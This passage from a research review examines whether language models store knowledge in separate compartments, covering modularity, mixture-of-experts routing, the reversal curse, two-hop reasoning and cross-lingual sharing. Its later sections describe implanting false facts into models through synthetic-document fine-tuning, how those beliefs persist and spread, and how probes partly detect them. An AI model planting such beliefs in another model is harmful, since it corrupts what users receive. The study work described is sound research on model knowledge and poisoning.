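| Containing errors | Division stays useful, unless the network gets better at discounting bad sources | Division shrinks | Quarantine breaks down, and errors are either corrected or spread |
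| Matching many sources | Answers depend more finely on context | Division shrinks only if the sources also come to agree | Answers agree in the contexts that training rewards, but not when the network imitates particular sources |

"Capacity" has to be defined more specifically for networks than for people, because extra layers and extra parameters can have opposite effects on how divided a network is. If someone made a network both deeper and wider and found no change, the two effects might have cancelled out.

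The middle column is the easiest to use in an experiment, because reliability and agreement can vary separately. Developers could train a network on sources that all repeat the same falsehood. If networks limit the influence of false claims because they are false, the falsehood should affect fewer of the network's other answers than a true claim would. If networks only match their sources, it should affect just as many. The opposite test uses accurate sources that give different answers. An encyclopedia from 1990 and one from 2020 will give different populations for Lagos, and both can be right. The network has no error to contain, but it still predicts text better if its answer depends on the text's date.

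### When networks develop modules

Researchers have long studied when networks divide into parts, but mostly by examining their wiring rather than what they know. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, simulated the evolution of small networks that received input from an eight-pixel "retina" and had to report whether its left and right halves each contained an object. A network can solve this by checking each half separately and then combining the results. In half the trials, selection rewarded only correct answers. In the rest, it also favoured networks with fewer and shorter connections, but only a quarter of the time. After 25,000 generations, the researchers measured the networks' modularity with a score, Q, which is higher when more of the connections fall within clusters than would in a random network.

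| | Correct answers only | Correct answers and cheap connections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials that put left and right inputs in separate modules | None | 56 per cent |
| Median accuracy | 98 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Generations needed to adapt when the question became "on either side?" | 65 | 3 |

Rewarding correct answers alone didn't produce modules, even though the task split neatly in two, because networks with perfect scores existed at every level of modularity. Adding a cost for connections did produce them, because the networks that solved the task at the lowest connection cost were modular. This cost also increased modularity somewhat on a task that required combining information from all eight pixels, so a network can be modular even when its task doesn't have separate parts. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) also reports that networks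 without a connection cost didn't evolve a hierarchy even when the task was hierarchical.

Networks trained by gradient descent, rather than evolved by random mutation as in these simulations, also seem to need a push toward modularity. According to *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), gradient descent on large networks tends not to find modular solutions even when the task is modular. Modules emerged when training included noise that grew with a neuron's activity, but not when the noise was independent of activity or absent.

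Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, got a similar result by penalising weights. They trained small networks on five arithmetic rules at once, such as a + b and ab, and added an L1 penalty on the absolute size of every weight, which pushes many weights to zero. They scored how far the important weights in each layer specialised in a single rule. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a strong one, while the first layer remained largely shared across rules.

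An L2 penalty, which grows with the square of each weight, produced much less specialisation. It shrinks weights without removing them. Developers of language models usually train with weight decay, which acts much like an L2 penalty, so ordinary training lacks what worked best here. Competition can also produce specialisation. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes image classifiers in which groups of neurons competed during training and developed specialities that nobody had assigned to them. In each of these cases, though, a researcher added something that made division advantageous.

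It is also hard to infer what a network's parts do from how it is wired. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) found that modules took on separate functions only when their wiring was extremely separate. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) trained networks with an added objective that pushed groups of neurons to differentiate. The groups' activity separated within the first 300 training steps, their wiring separated more slowly, and only half the trials ended with robust separation.

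### Separate neurons in language models

The best evidence that division can arise without such a push comes from large language models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) gave six models 46 tasks in the domains of language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they estimated which 0.1 per cent of neurons mattered most. These sets overlapped by 12.9 per cent on average for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. When the researchers disrupted the neurons for one task, accuracy fell by 25.9 per cent on other tasks in its domain and 2.5 per cent on tasks in other domains. GPT-2, an older model that couldn't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but not the kinds of reasoning from one another.

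The training error of these models includes no penalty for using more neurons. Han and colleagues suggest that the separation arises because of interference. Predicting the next word of a detective novel may take deduction, guesses about motives and the physics of a bullet's path at once, and these calculations would corrupt one another if they used the same neurons. Separate neurons would also let the model learn about one domain without overwriting another. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments found the separation without testing its cause.

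The separation is also only partial. Two random sets, each containing 0.1 per cent of the neurons, would overlap by about 0.1 per cent or less, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than they would by chance. Separate neurons also aren't fragments in Egan's sense, because all of a standard model's neurons run on every input, and Han and colleagues expect a model to combine the domains on the detective novel. Their results concern the skills a model uses and don't settle whether it has two incompatible views about who committed the murder.

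### Do mixture-of-experts models divide knowledge by subject?

Mixture-of-experts models come closer to having separate stores. Parts of each layer consist of smaller networks called experts, often 64 or 128 of them, and a router picks a few for each token. A model can then have far more weights than it uses at any one time, so using only part of the store does save computation, as in the processing-cost argument. Developers build in this division, but training determines what each expert does. Many people have assumed that experts specialise by subject, with one for medicine, say, and another for law.

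Some developers' reports support this. Text on different subjects uses noticeably different experts in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3, though there is little sign of this in Mixtral, according to Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick's *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026). They argue that these patterns come from how the model represents text. The router applies a linear calculation to the model's internal representation of each token, so tokens with similar representations go to similar experts. At the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the word "apple" goes to much the same experts in everyday text and in code, but the overlap falls in later layers. In the deeper layers of some models, however, prompts on unrelated subjects can use nearly identical experts.

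A router may rely mainly on the same few experts whatever the subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, sorted exam questions into nine subject areas and found that in three models the leading experts for any two areas overlapped by about 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Groups of two to five experts per layer took up to 70.5 per cent of the router's weight. These experts responded to words such as "the" and "suppose", while technical terms went to a changing set of others. By default the researchers recorded the router's choices only at the last token of each question, which could have inflated the overlap because exam prompts often end the same way. When they blocked the leading experts in a single layer of one model, its share of correct answers fell from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent, depending on the layer. They concede they didn't systematically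 compare this with blocking other experts.

Experts that do specialise seem to cover a mix of narrow topics. For each expert in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) found the 20 features of the text that best predicted when the router would choose it, then sorted all the features it had found into groups by meaning. If an expert covered one subject, its 20 features would fall into one group. They fell into about 11 on average, compared with about 17 if the features had been assigned at random, so an expert's topics are related, but only loosely.

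Lasy and colleagues think interference explains this too. Topics that seldom come up together can share an expert without interfering with each other, while topics that often come up together are better kept apart. This is the reverse of Cherniak's filing system, which would separate beliefs about Baltimore and New Brunswick because people rarely need both at once. A network can put them in the same expert for that reason.

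Training also discourages experts from specialising by subject. Developers usually penalise the router for sending too many tokens to a few experts. If they apply the penalty to small batches, which may contain only a few documents, the router has to spread a single subject over many experts to avoid the penalty.

But looking only at whole experts may miss some division. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that the important neurons inside each expert also vary with the subject, by more than the router's choices could explain. Separate sets of documents on the same subject had 51 to 76 per cent of these neurons in common, well above the overlap between different subjects.

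A direct comparison shows that ordinary training does little to encourage or discourage experts that specialize by subject. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) found that a standard mixture-of-experts model sorted tokens by word type, such as prepositions or proper names. When they kept only the quarter of its experts most relevant to a subject, its scores fell by more than 10 points. They then trained a model of the same size on the same text, with the added rule that all the tokens in a document had to use experts from a shared pool. Groups of its experts specialized in topics such as health and US politics, and a quarter of its experts scored only about 1 point lower on a subject than the whole model.

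When both models used all their experts, the one with the extra rule scored 0.8 to 1.9 points below the standard one on four of five sets of tests and 0.4 above it on the fifth. So dividing knowledge by subject lowers scores very little, but a standard model doesn't develop this division without the rule, much as Clune's networks didn't develop modules when selection rewarded only correct answers. The rule might also divide knowledge by source, since all the text in a document usually comes from one source. One of the groups that emerged was news reporting, which is a genre more than a subject. But the tests covered subjects such as mathematics and biology, so they don't show whether a journal's claims about a remedy and the sellers' claims would end up with different experts.

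## Do language models store the same knowledge in separate places?

Small language models sometimes learn the same content separately for each form in which it appears, which Howe and Wingate call compartmentalization. The duplicates take up capacity that the models could have used for other things. The evidence about larger models is mixed, and many of their failures look more like trouble retrieving a fact than like a result of storing it twice.

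It is hard to tell these apart from outside. Suppose a model names the composer of *Finlandia* when someone asks in English but fails when they ask in Swahili. The model might hold the fact and be unable to reach it from a Swahili question. It might also keep separate stores for the two languages and have filled only the English one. A single wrong answer fits both, which is the difficulty Bendaña and Mandelbaum had with badly organised and badly searched information. Some further checks help:

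| What the model has | Asked in the form it learned | Asked in another form | Further check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No information | Fails | Fails | Hints and written-out reasoning rarely help |
| Information it can't always reach | Succeeds | Fails | Hints or written-out reasoning help |
| Two copies | Succeeds | Succeeds | Changing one copy leaves the other as it was |

Duplicates are the easiest to miss, because a model with two good copies gives the right answer every time.

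### One text in eight alphabets

Howe and Wingate wrote one kind of text in several artificial alphabets to be sure that two texts had the same content. A tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. Theirs had 16,384 tokens, and they copied the list up to eight times with new numbers. If "apple" was token 500 in the first copy, it was token 16,884 in the second. An untrained network has no information that these are the same word, because it receives only the token numbers.

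The models had between 1.1 million and about 1 billion parameters and were trained on web text divided evenly among the copies. To reach one particular level of error, a model with 41.9 million parameters needed 5.0 times as many training steps with eight copies as with one. Longer training didn't make up the difference. A model with 14.7 million parameters ended with an error of about 5.67 bits per token with one copy, 0.22 bits more with two and 0.45 bits more with four. The final error also rose with the number of copies at the other sizes. A shortage of text probably wasn't the cause, because the models saw at least six times as much text as developers would normally use for models of their size.

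The more likely cause is a shortage of weights. Howe and Wingate filled the second alphabet with English, Russian or random tokens, and measured how well the model learned English in the first. Random tokens did not slow that learning, but English and Russian both did. So the model used up its capacity on text with patterns to learn, and when both alphabets held English, it learned much the same patterns twice.

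The model had the capacity for a solution shared across alphabets, but ordinary training did not produce one. When the researchers gave every copy of a token the same starting values, the model did as well with several alphabets as with one. They also took a model that had finished training on one alphabet, duplicated the weights that represent its tokens, and trained it for a further 2 per cent as many steps. It then handled two, four or eight alphabets with no extra error.

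So storing the same knowledge in separate places wastes a language model's capacity. The duplicates take up weights that could have stored something new, and they don't reduce the number of computation steps, because a standard network doesn't search its weights.

One of Howe and Wingate's experiments complicates this. They invented 15,000 people and trained a model with 35 million parameters on facts about them, written as biographies, questions and answers, or both.

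| Training text | Facts recalled in biography form |
| --- | --- |
| Biographies only | 83.8 per cent |
| Both forms, in separate alphabets | 51.5 per cent |
| Both forms, in one alphabet | 18.8 per cent |

Adding the second form greatly reduced the model's biographical recall, which again looks like waste. But the model did much better when the two forms used separate alphabets than when they shared one. Recall of the question-and-answer form was close to 100 per cent either way, so with a shared alphabet that form apparently displaced the other. Separation wastes capacity compared with one shared store, but it can still work better than a mixture in which the two forms interfere.

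### Translation practice

Learning to translate between alphabets usually didn't lead a model with 14.7 million parameters to use in one alphabet what it had learned in another. Howe and Wingate replaced between about 6 and 75 per cent of the training text with "translations", in which a passage appeared in one alphabet and then again in another. The model soon predicted the second half of these almost perfectly, but with most numbers of alphabets its error on ordinary text didn't improve.

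Translations began to help at eight alphabets. The same thing happened in a model with about 1 billion parameters, but it took a large share of translations. With eight alphabets, that model's error was 0.50 to 0.63 bits above the single-alphabet level when translations made up a quarter of the text or less, and 0.27 to 0.35 bits above it when they made up half or more. With two alphabets, adding translations slightly increased the error.

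Two other interventions had a similar threshold. Stronger weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, lowered the threshold from eight alphabets to six when three quarters of the text was translations, but it did not help with five. Howe and Wingate also rewarded the model directly for representing the same passage similarly in two alphabets. This removed about 83 per cent of the extra error at six alphabets and 84 per cent at eight, but only 26 per cent at four and none at two. When each training step compared a passage with 512 others instead of 32, the reward removed about 43 per cent of the extra error at two alphabets. So the threshold depends on the strength of the intervention.

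Howe and Wingate have no definite explanation for this result. One guess is that merging eight copies frees far more weights than merging two, so training benefits more from merging them. That would make merging less likely when a model has only a few versions of the same content, such as a fact that appears once in prose and once in a table. Most of these results come from single training runs, and the models process only 64 tokens at a time.

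Real languages share names and numerals, which give a network more clues than artificial alphabets do. Howe and Wingate trained models of 87 to 620 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Chinese Wikipedia. Some used one ordinary tokenizer for both languages, and others used two with no tokens in common. The models with one tokenizer learned English only slightly better than those with two, and both did worse than models trained on English alone. So these small models shared little between the languages early in training. English and Chinese Wikipedia also cover different things, so even a model that shared everything it could would gain less here than with copied alphabets. Howe and Wingate trained the larger models too briefly to tell whether the separation lasts, and they make no claim about models above 620 million parameters.

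### Why "A is B" doesn't teach "B is A"

The best-known failure of this kind is the reversal curse, named by Lukas Berglund and colleagues in 2023. They found that a model trained on "A is B" often couldn't complete "B is". In one of their invented examples, a model learns that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey through Time" but fails when asked who directed it.

Ordinary training explains this fairly well. A model learns to predict later words from earlier ones, so the sentence makes the title more probable after the name, but not the name more probable after the title. On this account the model lacks the reverse association, but it may still understand that relations can be reversed. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, a controlled experiment from 2026, distinguished a missing association from a failure to understand reversal, and attributed the errors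 to the order of the training text. Once the models had seen facts in both orders, they answered forward and reverse questions almost equally well.

A language model should fail to reverse some of the facts it learns. For example, learning "Fido is a dog" gives it no reason to complete "A dog is" with "Fido". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts a reverse question as a fair test only when the original fact supports the answer.

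Changing the training can fix the failure. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined what the repaired models had learned. They tried two methods that hide words and train the model to restore them. BERT-style training shows the model the words on both sides of the gap. Masked fine-tuning gives a left-to-right model a passage with gaps, followed by the complete passage, and trains it to predict the complete one. The researchers showed the models many facts in both directions, then tested them on facts they had seen only forwards.

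| Facts | Ordinary training | BERT-style training | Masked fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial symbols | Near 0 | 100 per cent | 99.5 per cent |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | Near 0 | 60.2 per cent | 16.7 per cent |
| Invented celebrities | Near 0 | 86.4 per cent | 45.0 per cent |

The experiments used small models trained from scratch on the symbols. For the other two sets, they used BERT-Large, an older Google model, and Gemma-3 4B, a Google model from 2025. Accuracy on the reverse question fell to zero in all three when training never hid the first item in a fact, such as the director's name. The models could answer that question only after training that required them to produce the name.

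A repaired model might store a fact once and read it in either direction, or it might have learned a second entry for the reverse. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on forward and reverse questions and found that the two were far apart. After masked fine-tuning, a simple classifier couldn't distinguish the change in activity between a fact and its own reverse from the change between a fact and an unrelated one. The researchers conclude that the models probably store the two directions separately.

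Some distance between the two representations is unavoidable, because the model is about to produce a name in one case and a title in the other. But if both directions used the same stored fact, their representations ought to be closer than those of two unrelated facts. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so the directions might be connected in a way it missed. A better test would change the forward fact and see whether the reverse answer changed too. The ordinary model seems to lack the reverse association, while the repaired model seems to store the fact twice, which nobody could tell from its answers.

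### Recognising what it can't recall

Large models learn from so much text that it probably states many facts in both directions. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI and Google on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and tried to separate facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. To test storage, they gave the model the article's text up to the answer. To test recall, they asked four questions without that text, two in the article's order and two in reverse.

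GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models tested, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent without written-out reasoning. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since a model had to answer all four questions correctly to count as recalling a fact but had to pass only one of two tests to count as storing it. The effect of question direction, scored separately, was smaller. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts it had stored when the question followed the article's order and 74 per cent when the order was reversed.

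Multiple-choice questions removed this difference. Nine of the models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The models are much like Lucille, who recognises Gretl's name but can't produce it. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and have trouble only with recall.

That may be too generous, because a model that has learned only the forward fact can still answer a reverse multiple-choice question. Asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, with Oasis among the options, it can check where each band first played and pick Oasis without any link from the club to the band. Reasoning could help in the same way, by suggesting bands to check, and it narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. These results show that the model has the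 information in some form, but not that it has it in both directions.

Written-out reasoning helped more generally: in models designed for it, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that the model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and far fewer of those it hadn't stored. This fits the second row of the first table, as does the effect of rarity. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most visited, but it recalled 63.3 per cent of the stored rare facts and 84.6 per cent of the stored popular ones.

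The kind of failure depended on model size. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, hadn't stored 85 per cent of the facts, while the largest, with 27 billion, hadn't stored 23 per cent. The share of facts that were stored but couldn't be recalled rose with size, peaking at 40 per cent without reasoning. Small models store few facts, so there are few they can fail to recall.

Howe and Wingate cite the same findings as a possible case of compartmentalization, with one store for encyclopedia text and another for questions. If models had a separate store for each phrasing, we would expect changing a question's wording to have an effect, but Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect. Their questions were all fairly similar in style, however, so this doesn't rule out separate stores for articles and questions.

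### Combining two facts

A model with one well-connected body of information should be able to combine facts it learned in different places. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this with invented people in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. A model might learn from separate documents that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" is called a two-hop question because the model has to identify Hay before it can find the city.

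Balesni and colleagues made 693 such chains and trained four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) on the individual facts. For 450 of the chains, they also trained the models on the two-hop question, with and without the reasoning written out, so that the models could learn to combine facts. They then tested the models on the other 243. All four models learned the individual facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out the intermediate step, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

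The models clearly held both facts. The order of a network's layers, as with Sibelius's birthplace, doesn't seem to fully explain the failure. If facts sat in random layers, about half the chains would be in the right order, and the models should have got about half the questions right. Forcing Llama to learn the facts about spouses in its earlier layers and the facts about birthplaces in its later ones didn't help either.

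They suggest that the model learns Hay in two roles. Training on Russ's marriage teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an answer, and training on Hay's birthplace teaches it to respond to "Hay" as part of a question. The internal pattern that produces a word may not be the one that works as a cue. If the model writes the word, it reads it back as ordinary input and can use it as a cue. This is a hypothesis, and extra training that encouraged Llama to represent Hay at the right moment didn't produce correct answers.

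The failure also depended on how the model had encountered the facts. Llama could combine two facts without written-out reasoning when both were in the same training document or in the prompt. It could sometimes do so when only one was new. For example, the researchers taught Llama that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Llama answered about 20 per cent of such questions correctly. It knew over 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones, so it would have scored around 64 per cent if it had always combined them. Llama therefore often failed to combine separately learned facts, but succeeded about a third of the time when it knew both.

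*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training models differently from the beginning would remove the barrier. The study trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models could answer 97 per cent of questions about a single fact, but only about 1 per cent of questions that combined two facts, such as when someone's friend was born. Enlarging the model from 124 million to 774 million parameters left the second figure at 1 per cent.

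They then added text that already combined two facts about some of the people. After further training on questions about three quarters of these people, the best version correctly answered 76 per cent of two-hop questions about the remaining quarter. For people who had never appeared in the combined text, every version stayed at 1 or 2 per cent. Text that named the friend as a middle step didn't help unless there was also text that left the friend out.

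Karmim and colleagues think the models learned associations for particular people instead of a general way of combining facts. If so, a model that answers a two-hop question may have stored the conclusion as a separate item, which would be another duplicate. The model would have to learn one for every combination that people might ask about. Learning these conclusions can also displace the original facts. In one version, recall of single facts about people outside the combined text fell from 97 to 40 per cent, probably because the biographies made up a smaller share of the training text.

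Separate storage can't fully explain the problem, because models have trouble even when the information they need is in their input. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which the input supplies a person's birth year through one intermediate link. Among models with general training, only those with 8 billion parameters, after a trillion tokens, clearly beat the 33.3 per cent expected from random guessing, scoring about 50 per cent. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage. These models lacked a reliable way to use one item in the input to find another.

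In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. As Balesni and colleagues describe it, Lindsey's team found two-hop reasoning, in which the model combines two facts, alongside shortcuts that go straight to the answer. So one model seems able to work out an answer from two facts and also store that answer directly.

### Languages that share concepts

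The clearest evidence for sharing comes from comparing languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that models use many of the same features for a concept such as plural number or past tense in very different languages. A feature is a pattern in a model's activity that researchers can connect with a meaning. Altering a shared feature had consistent effects across languages, so the models were actually using these features.

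Even small models share some features across languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that Llama 3.2 1B, which has about 1 billion parameters, has some features for particular languages and others common to all 15 languages studied. Suppressing the common features made the model's predictions worse by similar amounts in each language. This is evidence against the idea that small models learn every language separately, although Howe and Wingate's models were even smaller and trained much less.

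Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. We would expect this if larger models merge more of what they learn, and it goes against the guess that extra capacity lets models keep duplicates. But the comparison covers only two models, which may have differed in their training as well as their size.

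A model that shares grammar across languages may still store facts separately. It could use a single concept of a composer in every language and still learn who composed *Finlandia* separately in English and Swahili. Howe and Wingate cite work from 2025 by Omer Goldman and colleagues, who found that strong models answering without reasoning consistently failed in other languages on facts that Wikipedia gives in only one. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, a controlled study from 2025, traces failures like these to separate representations of the facts. The separation began very early in training and depended on how easily a model could detect the language of a text and how informative the language was. Models with more similar representations across languages also answered more accurately across them.

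As with the herbal remedy, training encourages a model to respond to the source of a text, and a language is a very easy source to recognise. But here the sources mostly agree, since English and Swahili texts say much the same about composers, so a model that separates them loses useful information.

Removing a fact is a more direct test for duplicates. If a model has one copy, deleting the fact in English should also delete it in Swahili, and if it has two, the Swahili copy should survive. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that forgetting often carried over to other languages, but unevenly and sometimes only in part, and concludes that models keep facts mainly in a shared space. The results rule out completely separate storage for each language, but partial forgetting could equally mean that a model shares some facts and duplicates others,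 or that each fact has a shared part and a part for each language.

Sharing also lets one language affect another. *Double Trouble* (2026) trained 40 models, some on English alone and some on English plus one of eight other languages. In 32 comparisons, learning a second language changed the relations among English concepts more than those relations differed between two English-only models. The same concept could move in opposite directions depending on the second language. Separate stores would prevent this sort of influence, whether it helps or harms the model's English.

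### Facts with and without neighbours

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept each question the same and added misleading text, whereas the experiments above changed the form of a question or made the model combine facts. They used 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. After they added text favouring a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8 per cent. In one example, the model correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, then changed its answer when other speakers agreed on Jacob Palis.

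The model plainly had the fact and could reach it, at least when nothing else was in the way. Xu and colleagues think it can hold such a fact in two ways. Structured knowledge fits with what the model knows about related things, while brittle knowledge is an isolated item that the model has memorised. To tell which it is, they asked about eight related facts, on average, for each original one, and calculated

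S = p* × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where p* is how often the model answers the original question correctly and p₁ to pₘ are how often it answers the *m* related ones correctly. If p* is 1 and each of the others is 0.9, the score is 0.9. If seven of eight related answers are always right and one is always wrong, the score is 0, which seems harsh.

For each of four models, they took facts that the model always got right and compared the lowest-scoring 35 per cent with the highest-scoring 35 per cent. The table shows how much accuracy fell when the prompt included misleading remarks from another speaker.

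| Model | Fall for low-scoring facts | Fall for high-scoring facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7 per cent | 16.0 per cent |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.8 per cent | 17.6 per cent |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 22.6 per cent | 11.3 per cent |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3 per cent | 18.7 per cent |

Facts with well-known neighbours were harder to dislodge in every model. These falls were much smaller than in the first experiment, so how brittle a model looks depends a lot on the pressure applied. The gap between low- and high-scoring facts showed no clear trend with size in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

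The score doesn't quite measure coherence, though, because it counts how many related answers are correct, not whether they agree with one another. A model with a consistent but false picture of Viana's career would score badly, and one trained on a lot of text about him would score well even if it had learned each fact separately. Changing an answer can also be reasonable, since someone who hears several people agree on a different name has some reason to doubt their own memory. Xu and colleagues also tested a case that gave the model no such reason, in which the speakers made true remarks about the wrong person and didn't answer the question. As these remarks accumulated, accuracy on low-scoring facts kept dropping sharply, while accuracy on high-scoring ones stayed fairly stable.

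Letting the model reason didn't reliably help. Written-out reasoning increased the fall for Qwen2.5's low-scoring facts from 25.7 to 31.6 per cent, perhaps because the model reasoned from the misleading text. Asking it to reconsider its answer in a second turn usually reduced the fall. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, where the prompt contained nothing misleading, reasoning mostly recovered facts the model couldn't otherwise reach.

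Xu and colleagues also taught Qwen2.5 32B 100 facts it had got wrong. Training on reworded versions of each question brought its accuracy to 92.4 per cent. They then trained a copy of that model further to give the same answer whatever related or irrelevant text came before the question, and its accuracy was 93.0 per cent. When the text before the question was misleading, the first model scored 30.9 per cent and the second 60.6. They measured only the answers, so we can't tell whether the extra training gave the model a single, better-connected version of each fact or more separate ways to reach the same answer, which is what Coda-Forno and colleagues suspect the reversal fixes do.

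## Do errors stay contained in language models, or spread?

When developers fine-tune a language model on an error, the error often spreads well beyond the subject of the training. The error is more likely to stay tied to one context if the training data also include ordinary material that conflicts with its wider effects. We would expect this pattern if training fits a network to its many sources. The pattern gives little support to the idea that training isolates beliefs because they are unreliable.

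Researchers have tested both routes in Egan's damage-control argument, inference and behaviour, by deliberately introducing an error into a language model and looking for effects elsewhere.

### Baking a cake at 450°F

In early work on model editing, researchers changed the weights that seemed to store a fact, for example to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They mostly checked whether the model could state the new fact. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues examined what they called ripple effects, the other facts that ought to change along with the edited one, such as the country the tower is in.

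Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, looked for much more distant consequences. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, 24 false facts, one at a time, by three methods:

- **Prompting:** they put a persuasive statement of the fact in the model's instructions.
- **Weight editing:** they used a method called AlphaEdit to change the weights directly.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning:** they trained the model on 40,000 documents that another model had written as though the fact were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

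One of the false facts was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these requests mentioned the false fact, but hotter ovens would affect all three answers.

Prompting and synthetic documents both made the model use most of the false facts in tasks like these. A false law of gravity even changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Weight editing mostly failed, and the errors it introduced stayed contained only because it changed so little. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest, so the model kept using what it had learned before.

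The synthetic documents are a weaker test of inference than they seem. Slocum and colleagues based them on a long description of a world in which the fact was true, and that description included some of the fact's implications. The model may therefore have learned some of the consequences directly from the documents instead of inferring them. They also found that varied documents spread a fact further than paraphrases of the description did, perhaps because the varied documents covered more consequences. Training on 40,000 documents that agree is also very different from training on a few false sentences from the web. The experiment shows that a model can build a false fact into much of what it does, but not that every mistake in its training text will spread like this.

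### Using a law and calling it false

The model mostly kept the implanted beliefs even when the researchers told it that it had just been trained on something false, and even when a second model argued against those beliefs for several turns. Under the same pressure, it often abandoned beliefs that came only from a prompt.

More reasoning also barely changed a model's belief in false facts. Slocum and colleagues implanted six in Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning, and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case it noted that 350°F was the common advice for cakes and still chose 450°F. This supports Egan's claim that an agent can be stuck with a false belief however much it thinks. It is stronger evidence than most of the experiments on people, where attention removed much of the effect. But the model could draw only on its own memory, and beyond 1,200 tokens it repeated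 itself, so the experiment couldn't show what more useful reasoning would do.

The more obviously false facts were less secure. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it what was wrong with a text containing the law, it could identify the law as false. This looks like fragmented belief, since the kind of task determined which belief guided the answer. The division was in a bad place, as it was for the people who read about the warehouse fire, because the model used the false law in its calculations, where it did the most harm, and the true one in its criticism.

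The researchers also checked whether implanted falsehoods look different inside the model. They put 20 false facts and 20 true ones into a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. It identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. So implanted falsehoods often differ internally from ordinary knowledge, though the model may still use them. This difference may not reflect doubt, because the synthetic documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web text, and the classifier may have detected that style.

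### Spread without inference

A false belief can also affect answers that have nothing to do with it. Slocum and colleagues found that a model trained only on synthetic documents brought up the implanted fact in reply to unrelated questions. They reduced this by adding web pages to the training data and putting a marker at the start of each synthetic document.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 documents each, with one false fact per copy. They then asked the copies whether various things were real or fictional, using a mix of real things, things from well-known fiction, such as Hogwarts, and inventions, such as the "Ondari River". The copies had become worse at telling the real things from the rest, though their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hadn't measurably fallen.

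The existence of the Ondari River doesn't follow from a false claim about, say, Jupiter. If a model accepts that the river exists after training on such a claim, the training may have changed weights that the model also uses to judge what is real. McCloskey and Cohen found this kind of interference between lessons in 1989. An error in a network can therefore cause damage through shared weights as well as through inference, and a barrier that blocked only inferences wouldn't prevent the damage through shared weights.

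### Insecure code and bad advice

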